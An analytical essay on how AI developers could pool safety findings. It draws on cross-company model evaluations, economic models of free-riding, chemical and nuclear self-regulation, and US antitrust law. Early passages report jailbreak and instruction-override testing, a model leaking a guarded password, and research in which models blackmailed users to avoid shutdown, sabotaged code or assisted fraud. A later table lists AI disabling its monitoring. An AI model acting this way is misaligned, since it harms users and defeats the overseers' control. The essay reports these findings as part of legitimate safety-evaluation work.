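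| What OpenAI tested | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The best results, slightly ahead of o3 | o3 close behind, the others further back |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Answering factual questions without browsing | Refused up to 70% of questions | o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers |
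| Scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | Sonnet 4 did well, Opus 4 less well | o3 did well, o4-mini less well |

Anthropic's tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's most robust model was o3. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

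The scores are not a fair ranking. OpenAI's staff had found many of the prompts in the first row by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. A different set of prompts might expose weaknesses in Claude. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test Claude matched o3 after OpenAI allowed for them. Both companies deliberately chose difficult situations, so the results do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

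### What testing can find that a report may leave out

The individual failures are more informative than the scores. In one of OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 had to guard a password, and a user told it to repeat all its instructions. The model recognised the request as a trick and decided to return nothing, but it then included the password when explaining this decision to the user. A report that the model "recognises attempts to extract secrets" would have been true but would not have shown that it revealed the password.

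Testing by a rival also raises questions the developer never thought to ask. OpenAI said some of Anthropic's tests, including those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", went beyond the areas it had been concentrating on, but that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation, and it also promoted improvements in GPT-5, launched earlier that month. If its account is accurate, the exercise mostly confirmed known problems, which is still useful because the confirmation came from a competitor.

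A tester can also run the same test on several firms' models to see whether they share a fault, without waiting for a firm to report it. Anthropic's researchers have done this without a reciprocal arrangement. In 2025 they reported experiments in which models from several developers, including Anthropic, blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The researchers published their findings, so developers outside the Forum could read them too.

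Direct testing also has limits. A tester sees how a model behaves in situations the tester invents, whereas the developer may have records from millions of real users. Joint tests are also slow to organise. OpenAI said common testing tools and standards would make it easier to repeat the exercise, and suggested that government testing institutes could help. The two companies also tested only models that were already on sale. If one company had seen an unreleased model sabotage its monitoring, the other could have learned of it only through access to that model or a candid report.

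## Why would a firm tell its rivals what it has learned?

When a developer warns its rivals about a failure in its own model, its engineers have to write the report and its lawyers have to check it, but the rivals get nearly all the benefit. The developer may therefore prefer to read other firms' reports without sharing its own, which is known as free-riding. Free-riding can leave a pool with few or no reports even when every member wants the pool to work.

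### Five firms with one report each

Suppose five firms have each learned something useful. Filing a report costs a firm $4, and the report is worth $3 to each of the other four. Each report therefore gives the group a net gain of $8. If all five firms file, each spends $4, receives reports worth $12, and is $8 better off.

But a firm gains nothing from its own report, so it saves 4 by staying silent, whatever the others do.

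| What one firm does | Its gain if the other four file | Its gain if nobody else files |
|---|---|---|
| Files a report | 8 | −4 |
| Stays silent but can still read the reports | 12 | 0 |
| Stays silent and loses access | 0 | 0 |

As long as silent firms keep their access, a firm does better in both columns by staying silent than by filing. All five firms therefore stay silent and end up with 0 instead of 8. FS-ISAC, the banks' sharing center, has roughly these rules, yet some banks report anyway, perhaps because their security staff know each other and expect favors in return.

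### Shutting out firms that don't share

The obvious remedy is to send reports only to firms that have filed one. If the other four firms file, the fifth nets 8 by filing and 0 by staying out, so it files too. However, this works only if enough firms take part. A firm gives up 4 by filing and gets back 3 if one other firm files, or 6 if two do. The pool therefore needs at least three active members, and the first to file has to trust that two more will follow. Government money and pressure may have helped ASIAS and FS-ISAC get enough members to start.

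Members can also punish a firm that withholds its report by excluding it later. The firm gains 4 by withholding for a year, since it gets 12 instead of 8, but then loses 8 for each year it is excluded. A one-year exclusion is therefore enough to deter it only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. With a ten-year exclusion, the firm would lose 80, so even a 6% chance is enough. If the other members can never tell that a firm withheld a report, exclusion won't deter it, however long it lasts.

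It is often hard to tell whether a firm is withholding safety information. A firm that files nothing may be hiding a failure or may not have had one, so shutting out every silent firm would punish the safest. Firms could also get round the rule by filing something trivial. If a worthless report costs 1 to write, a firm that files one while the other four are honest ends up with 11. Each honest firm ends up with 5, because it now receives only three useful reports. If all five firms file worthless reports, each loses 1.

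Excluding an airline also does harm that the table leaves out. Without the shared warnings, its passengers face more risk though they did nothing wrong, and the other members lose whatever the airline might have reported. A consortium that cares about safety will therefore hesitate to exclude a member.

### When a safer rival takes your customers

The example so far assumes that the sender does not mind if its rivals improve, but competitors often do. Suppose each rival that reads the report improves its product and takes sales worth 2 from the sender. The sender then loses 12 by filing, instead of 4, which is as much as it gains from all the reports it receives. The threat of exclusion no longer gives it a reason to file. If it loses only 1 to each rival, it is still 4 better off by filing.

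If the rivals' gain of 3 includes the 2 they take from the sender, the five firms together gain nothing from the report, though their customers may still be much safer. A consortium that serves only its members' interests has no reason to ask for such a report, but a regulator does.

### When sharing replaces a firm's own efforts

Economists examined these incentives soon after the first ISACs opened. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Each firm tries to minimise

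P(x, y) L + x

where x is its own spending, y is the part of its partner's spending that it benefits from through sharing, P is the chance of a security breach, and L is the loss if one happens.

In the simplest case, what a firm learns from its partner replaces its own spending dollar for dollar. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on security without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each then cuts its spending to about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from its partner, for the same total of 10. Both firms save a third of their budgets, but breaches are just as likely as before, so a government that promoted sharing to make computers more secure would not achieve its aim.

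In other cases security improves. One of the paper's examples sets the chance of a breach at 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is the value of the knowledge it receives from others. If a breach would cost 100, a firm on its own does best by spending 9, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. If it also receives shared knowledge worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4 and the chance drops to 5%. In another example the firm cuts its spending so far that the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses. Customers whose data it holds may not be better off, since the calculation covers only the firms' own losses.

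Gordon and colleagues then let the firms decide how much to share, and proved that the only stable outcome is no sharing. This is a stronger result than the five-firm example, because here sharing harms the sender only indirectly. If one firm shares more, its partner spends less on security and so has less knowledge to share in return. Each firm therefore withholds what it knows to keep its partner spending on security.

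The proof applies to firms that decide only once whether to share. ISAC members deal with each other for years, so they can punish a firm that withholds information if they can identify it. Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. These results fit the theory, but companies could also have kept quiet out of embarrassment, and many may not have belonged to an ISAC.

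### When sharing encourages firms to do more

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then compete on price. Customers buy more from a firm they trust, and they trust it more if it learns from a partner that also invests. Sharing and investment then reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both.

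Firms that sell similar products are under pressure to undercut each other. If one firm's information makes customers more confident in its rival, the rival can raise its price, and the first firm can then charge more too. The model therefore predicts more sharing in more competitive industries. It also predicts that larger firms will share more, because an improvement in security is worth more to a firm with more sales. But part of what the firms gain comes from higher prices, which their customers pay.

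These results hold only if sharing by one firm makes its partner more attractive to customers. If it makes the partner less attractive, the firms share nothing. Even when sharing helps the partner, the firms never share everything, because each additional disclosure makes it more likely that news of a breach will leak and drive customers away. The results also require that one firm's investment in security does not take too many customers from the other.

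The two papers disagree largely because Gordon and colleagues count only the cost of breaches and of preventing them, while Gal-Or and Ghose also count the effect on sales. The type of information probably matters as well. A finished filter that blocks a known jailbreak can save another developer work, but a warning that models have begun to deceive their testers creates more work, because each developer now has to check its own models.

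Later work, such as *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Hackers*, extends this kind of analysis to attackers but does not test the two papers' predictions about firms. A direct test would compare firms' security budgets and breaches before and after they joined an ISAC. In the US government's automated exchange, one company came to supply most of the indicators while everyone else could still receive them. This may reflect free-riding, but the same pattern would appear if most members had little to report.

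### Reasons for silence that have nothing to do with free-riding

A free-rider would agree to a binding deal in which every firm reports, but a firm that fears a lawsuit might refuse it. Suppose a report carries a 10% chance of a court judgment of 100 against the sender. The expected cost of filing rises from 4 to 14, but the firm can still receive at most 12 from the other four, so it would rather be shut out of the pool than file.

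| Reason for silence | Would the firm accept a binding deal in which every firm reports? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Yes | Access only for contributors, payment for reports, audits |
| Lawsuits | Probably not | Limits on using the report in court |
| Regulatory penalties | Probably not | A promise not to punish honest mistakes that a firm reports |
| Reputation | Perhaps, because all firms would look fallible | De-identification |
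| Trade secrets | Perhaps, if it received secrets of similar value | Reporting the danger without the technique behind it |

Airlines joined ASIAS after it had addressed several of these fears. De-identification and legal protection make reporting less risky, but they don't give free-riders a reason to report. They can even make free-riding harder to stop, because members can't tell who isn't reporting when the reports don't show who filed them. A trusted third party can get around this problem by keeping a private count of each firm's contributions.

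Firms also need to trust whoever receives the report. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how Next Generation Software Services, a security company, cut ties with the government-sponsored reporting center CERT in January 2003. The company said CERT had passed on vulnerabilities it had reported, and that the information had reached potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list. A firm that had heard about either case might stay silent even if it had fully intended to contribute.

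### Responsible Care, a promise that nobody checked

The chemical industry is an example of firms making a joint commitment and each assessing its own compliance. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of US chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that such codes have appeared in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

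The US chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme is a code of conduct with more than 100 management practices, though members also exchange advice at workshops. As in an information pool, members are tempted to benefit without contributing, because every chemical company gains from a better public image, including one that has done nothing to improve its own plants. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified such collective action problems as a weakness of the programme in Australia.

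The codes required companies to keep reducing their pollution but did not say by how much. Each year a company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

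King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report, to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

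Comparing raw emissions would have been unfair to big companies and to those that make dirtier products. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than its estimate counted as a poor performer. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for size, public visibility and other differences.

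Members polluted more than average for their line of business, which suggests that companies with something to hide or something to learn were more eager to join. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the pace of reduction increased among companies outside the programme and hardly changed among members.

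This is good evidence that the programme did not make members cut emissions faster, and weaker evidence that it made them cut more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And the study measured routine emissions, not accidents like Bhopal, so it could have missed any progress members made in preventing accidents.

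The industry later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Basta, in the trade press, later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. By King's own account, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outsiders using public data helped bring about improvements that the association's board had not made.

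### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

The US nuclear industry chose a much more intrusive arrangement. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission said the industry should set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US nuclear utility belongs to it and pays dues.

INPO pools information much as ASIAS does. Its analysts screen reports of unusual events at power plants and warn all the utilities about problems that could occur elsewhere. In February 1990, for example, it warned them about a type of relief valve that had caused trouble at several plants, in some cases because its nozzles were wrongly adjusted. A utility that knew only about its own badly set valve might have blamed its maintenance crew.

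INPO inspects plants rather than relying on utilities to volunteer their weaknesses. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspected each plant about every 17 months in the period covered by GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). By 2011 they were visiting every 24 months and had 104 reactors to cover, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Inspection largely solves the problem that makes exclusion fail in the five-firm example, because a visiting engineer can see a badly maintained pump even if nobody has reported it.

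INPO has no legal power over a utility, so it depends on embarrassment and money. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. If a utility is slow to respond, INPO can take the matter to the utility's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and its pressure has since led to leadership changes and can lead to a shutdown.

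Insurance makes a bad rating expensive. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored company that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power, and the rating affects a plant's premium and coverage. The commentator Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. But GAO found that the companies insuring utilities against claims from the public did not receive the reports, so the ratings affected only part of a plant's insurance.

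Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considered this self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires them to share the cost of compensating the victims of a major accident. In the five-firm example, suppose making a rival safer saves the reporting firm 1 by reducing its share of a common disaster. With four rivals, it saves 4, which just covers the cost of the report. If the saving is any larger, the firm will report even if no other firm does.

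Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by helping each other, because government regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Ohio that helped one in Arizona was unlikely to lose customers to it.

INPO's effect on plant safety is harder to measure, because all the utilities joined, leaving no comparison group, and the government also tightened its own regulation after Three Mile Island. The nuclear engineer Lochbaum (2008) points to serious failures at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a near miss, and at D.C. Cook in Michigan. Both plants had to close for more than a year. INPO's standards are stricter than the law, so a plant that breaks the law has already fallen below them. Lochbaum concludes that INPO failed to enforce its standards at these plants. That seems right, although a count of failures leaves out any plants that INPO corrected in time.

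### What the regulators contributed

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed performance | Each company | Inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | Fellow chief executives, an insurer, government inspectors |
| What a poor performer faced | Gentle pressure | A low ranking, higher premiums, a complaint to its board |
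| What a rival's accident could cost | Reputation, new regulation | Reputation, new regulation, a share of the compensation |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, and the utilities knew that INPO could take its concerns about a plant there. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC also makes it harder to hide a failure. Utilities must report significant events directly to the agency, those reports are public, and NRC inspectors work at the plants.

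Fear of new regulation helped create Responsible Care in the chemical industry, but no agency enforced its codes. The government's main contribution was the emissions database, which King and Lenox used to discover that members were lagging. Even with those data, the association would have struggled to discipline anyone, because its codes set no required level of emissions.

A regulator can also rely too much on an industry body. GAO found that the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The cut was small for an agency that carried out about 6,000 other inspections a year, and GAO found no sign that INPO's evaluations were replacing the NRC's own inspections by 1991. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC chose not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. The NRC's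 notices are public and INPO's warnings are not, so people living near the plants did not get the information. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless.

INPO argued that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. The campaign group Public Citizen later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO had raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Some difference is to be expected, since INPO looks for faults that break no law. Still, the comparison suggests that INPO was finding real problems and that the public had no other way to learn of some of them.

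The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 disaster, considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. It concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It also found that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, had opposed incident-reporting rule changes that would have helped identify safety risks. A body that lobbies for an industry has a reason to keep bad news from the authorities. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, wrote in a slide presentation that INPO does not act as the industry's advocate and that self-regulation is "not sufficient". The Frontier Model Forum's policy against lobbying is a point in its favour.

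### Deposits, audits and insurance

A consortium could also pay for reports. In the five-firm example, each firm might leave a deposit of 5 and get it back when it files a report. Filing costs a firm 4 but gets it back 5, so every firm files and the fund breaks even. Someone has to judge the quality of each report, or firms will recover their deposits by filing trivial ones. The deposit would also penalize safe firms, since a firm with no failures to report would lose its money. Ordinary membership fees like FS-ISAC's do not have this effect, because a member pays the same whether or not it reports.

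Gordon and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme. Each firm pays for the losses its partners suffer and receives a fixed refund equal to the losses those partners would expect if every firm spent and shared at the ideal level. Each firm then has the same reason to prevent a partner's breach as to prevent its own. But the organisers must verify every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk. The nuclear utilities' shared liability gives them a cruder version of this incentive without those calculations.

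Audits need less information. Suppose auditors examine one firm in five each year and always find what it has withheld. The penalty must then exceed 20 to deter a firm that saves 4 by staying silent. A firm shut out of the pool for three years would lose 24, so a consortium could deter free-riding without the power to impose fines. But the auditors would have to see internal incident records, which a firm worried about lawsuits or trade secrets wants to keep private.

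In some ways, the members of the Frontier Model Forum are more like the chemical companies than the nuclear utilities. They compete hard for the same customers, and the Forum's public descriptions of their agreement mention no inspections and no penalty for withholding information. But like the utilities, they could all suffer from one member's disaster, through tighter regulation or a loss of public trust. An insurer that covered several developers would have a financial reason to ask each one what had gone wrong and to charge more to those that would not answer. It would first need enough incident data to set a sensible price, and developers would have to want the cover enough to supply that data.

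## Does antitrust law stop competitors from sharing safety information?

Deposits, audits and expulsion all require agreements between competitors, which antitrust law exists to police. US law gives firms considerable freedom to exchange facts about dangers, but much less freedom to agree on a response, especially one that keeps a product off the market. Lawyers disagree about how much this hinders AI developers. In July 2026 four members of Congress introduced a bill that would exempt both kinds of cooperation from antitrust law.

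### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would ban ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. The section also covers only agreements, so a developer that delays its model after a bad test result does not violate it, even if rivals notice and separately decide to wait.

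Courts mainly use two tests. The per se rule covers agreements that almost always harm competition, such as fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up customers. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants cannot argue that the prices were fair or that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

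The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, and customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses. In the earlier five-firm example, each firm gained 8 when all five filed a report. Suppose a court could find that the exchange cost customers 100. One firm can be liable for the whole trebled sum of 300, so even a 3% chance of losing means an expected loss of 9, more than the 8 it gains. A company's lawyers can therefore reasonably object to an exchange even if they think it is probably legal.

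### When exchanging information becomes illegal

Competitors can keep prices up by exchanging price information, even without agreeing on a price. *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States. A company would, on request, tell a rival the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. The companies supplied about 90% of the region's boxes, and their boxes were much alike. A seller who knew a rival's quote had little reason to go far below it. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had limited price competition and broke the law.

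Nine years later, *United States v. United States Gypsum* concerned plasterboard makers who telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering customers. The Court said that exchanging even price information can sometimes make a market more competitive, so such exchanges are not illegal per se. It said courts should look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

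AI developers face a higher antitrust risk when they share information because a few firms make most of the leading models, but the kind of information shared for safety usually reduces that risk. A rival that receives a jailbreak learns nothing about the sender's future prices and has no new reason to raise its own. US officials made a similar argument about cyber threat information in 2014. The greater risk is that staff will also discuss commercial plans, for example if an engineer mentions that fixing the jailbreak will delay a launch until spring.

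Federal antitrust guidance on health care used to set conditions for sharing data, which companies in other industries also followed. A third party had to collect the data, the figures had to be at least three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. ASIAS roughly meets the conditions, because MITRE holds the records and the pooled results take months to appear. The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to meet them with only six members, and information about a jailbreak may be of little use after three months.

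### Why safety is a weak defence

The Supreme Court dealt with safety directly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that defendants cannot argue "that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress can make an exception if competition is too dangerous in some trade.

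AI developers who defended a joint slowdown by claiming that the race to release models leaves too little time for testing would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They have a better defence for sharing information about jailbreaks, because customers want models that are hard to misuse and sharing helps every firm make one. The Court left room for that kind of argument when it accepted that some professional rules can promote competition.

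### From a shared jailbreak to a delayed release

No court appears to have ruled on safety cooperation between AI developers, so the grades below are a judgement about how the older cases would apply.

| What the developers do | Likely test | Legal risk | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Rule of reason | Low | Talk of prices or launch dates would raise it |
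| Share test results for an unreleased model | Rule of reason | Moderate | A third party that passed on only the danger would lower it |
| Agree on a testing standard | Rule of reason | Low if optional, higher if compulsory | A standard that shut out rivals would raise it |
| Agree to delay a release | Possibly the per se rule | High | A short delay for a specific danger would lower it somewhat |

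Suppose one developer tells another that its next model can help a novice grow a virus and that the safeguards will take three more months. The second developer learns of a danger that its own model may share. It also learns that its rival will be late, so it can delay its own launch or a price cut. If it spends the extra time on testing, the public may be safer. But a court could treat the reduced competitive pressure as the harm, even though a safety researcher would see it as the main benefit.

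A testing standard is less risky because each firm still decides what to sell and when. But an established firm can distort the standard to hurt a challenger, as happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading maker of such devices sat on the society's boiler-code subcommittee and helped produce a letter suggesting that a design like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The leading maker's salesmen then used the letter to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI testing body can reduce this risk by letting outsiders comment, as the Forum is doing with its jailbreak ratings, and by leaving each developer free to ignore the result.

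Developers who agree to delay a release are agreeing to limit what they supply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article supporting the 2026 bill, warns that courts might treat such an agreement as illegal per se, and that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

The article also explains why developers might want one. Foreign companies distil leading American models, and developers can slow them by offering a powerful new model only to trusted customers for a while. But if several developers have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one of them. If three developers each independently had a 70% chance of restricting access, the chance that all three would do so is 34%.

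A government can order every developer to delay a launch without any agreement between them. It can also collect test results from each firm separately and warn the others of a danger without revealing anyone's launch date. Antitrust law therefore restricts a consortium much more than a regulator. Competitors may lobby together for a compulsory delay, because US courts protect joint appeals to government, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

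Antitrust law also complicates expelling free-riders, because members that expel a firm for not sharing are acting jointly against a competitor. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat expulsion from a buying cooperative as illegal per se without evidence that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that rivals needed. A developer expelled from a small exchange would therefore have a weak case, but its case would grow stronger as the exchange became more useful.

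### The missing guidelines

From 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. The largest AI developers hold too much of their market to have relied on the safety zone, so they mainly lost an explanation of how officials would analyse a collaboration.

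The agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines in 2026. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute were among those who asked for guidance on AI security, according to a Just Security article published that summer. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. But the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when the article came out, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

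A company can instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. A letter does not prevent customers, rivals or state governments from suing. Just Security adds that these procedures often take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay is a good reason not to request a letter for every jailbreak, but a weaker reason not to request a single letter for a standing arrangement. The Forum's staff spent about a year preparing its information-sharing agreement, so the department could have reviewed a draft during that time.

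In 1984, Congress created another option for joint research, which it later extended to joint production and standards bodies. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partners in a joint research venture can notify both agencies, which publish a notice. If the venture later loses an antitrust case over what it disclosed, it pays only actual damages. In the example above, this would cut the expected cost of a lawsuit from 9 to 3, leaving the firm with a reason to share.

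Just Security dismisses this option for most AI security work because useful exchanges seldom involve a formal contract. That seems right for two engineers comparing notes on the evening a jailbreak appears. But the Forum already has a written agreement between six companies, and the Act's definition of a joint venture includes exchanging and analysing research information. The Act would not help with a joint delay, because it excludes most agreements that restrict how members market their own products.

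### Is the law the real obstacle?

The best evidence that antitrust law has prevented useful cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. In congressional testimony quoted by Just Security, he said members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is more persuasive than a general complaint about legal uncertainty because he identified a specific discussion that members had not had.

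His distinction also fits the case law. To identify a distiller, developers can compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and "hashed" prompts, which let two firms check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other. None of this information concerns prices. But an agreement to counter the distiller by closing its accounts or refusing to deal with its reseller could look like a boycott.

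The Just Security article goes too far when it asserts that US companies are not working together to stop distillation. Bloomberg Law had already reported that three Forum members were sharing information to detect it, and Meserole's testimony implies that members had at least discussed detection. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival developers without new guidance or legal protection. In 2025, six developers signed the Forum's agreement, which covers even dangerous capabilities, without either. The law evidently did not prevent a formal channel, though the agreement does not show how freely the developers' engineers talk.

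The article's writers are not neutral. They disclose that they developed a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the bill's sponsors input on the text and supports the bill. They also rely partly on what developers' employees say off the record. An employee may find it easier to blame the lawyers than to admit that the company doesn't want to help a rival, and the article accepts that competition and personal rivalries may be part of why companies don't share.

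OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed in September 2026, saying OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. He cited the airlines as a precedent. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the FAA helps run ASIAS and airlines do not use it to agree on which aircraft to ground.

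Lehane and Meserole may both be right, since Lehane meant safety work in general and Meserole meant a joint response to distillers. Neither was discussing an agreement to slow development. But three days before Lehane spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. Such public statements are not an agreement, but a plaintiff trying to prove one would certainly quote them.

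Some developers seem to think that a joint slowdown needs new legal protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for such a slowdown.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that Congress should leave the law alone but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation and asked for prompt review letters. Another worried that officials would start to weigh safety against lost competition, which the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid and which they are not trained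 to do. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber chose whom to ask, so they are better evidence of the range of expert views than of how common each view is.

On this evidence, antitrust law is a minor obstacle to sharing vulnerabilities but a major one to agreeing on a delay. In the cases in between, such as sharing unreleased test results or acting jointly against distillers, the companies' main difficulty seems to be that nobody has told them what the law allows. Guidance would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or address export controls, which Meserole named as another source of uncertainty.

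### What the 2026 bill would allow

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, alongside Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The bill copies the approach of the 2015 cybersecurity law and lists six kinds of risk that firms could work on together.

| Covered risk | Example |
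|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a body under their control, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A state-controlled company distils a US model to plan cyberattacks |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A model guides a novice through growing a virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | An AI agent shuts down part of a power grid |
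| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or switch it off | A model disables its monitoring software |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above | Automated research produces a model that its developer cannot contain |
| Outsiders could gain unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries | A weakness lets an intruder copy the model |

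The fourth risk matters most for pooling because, unlike the Forum's published examples of vulnerabilities, it covers deceptive or evasive behaviour by a developer's own model even when nobody has attacked the model. The bill leaves out many everyday harms, such as encouragement of self-harm, so ordinary antitrust law would still apply to developers who shared information about those harms.

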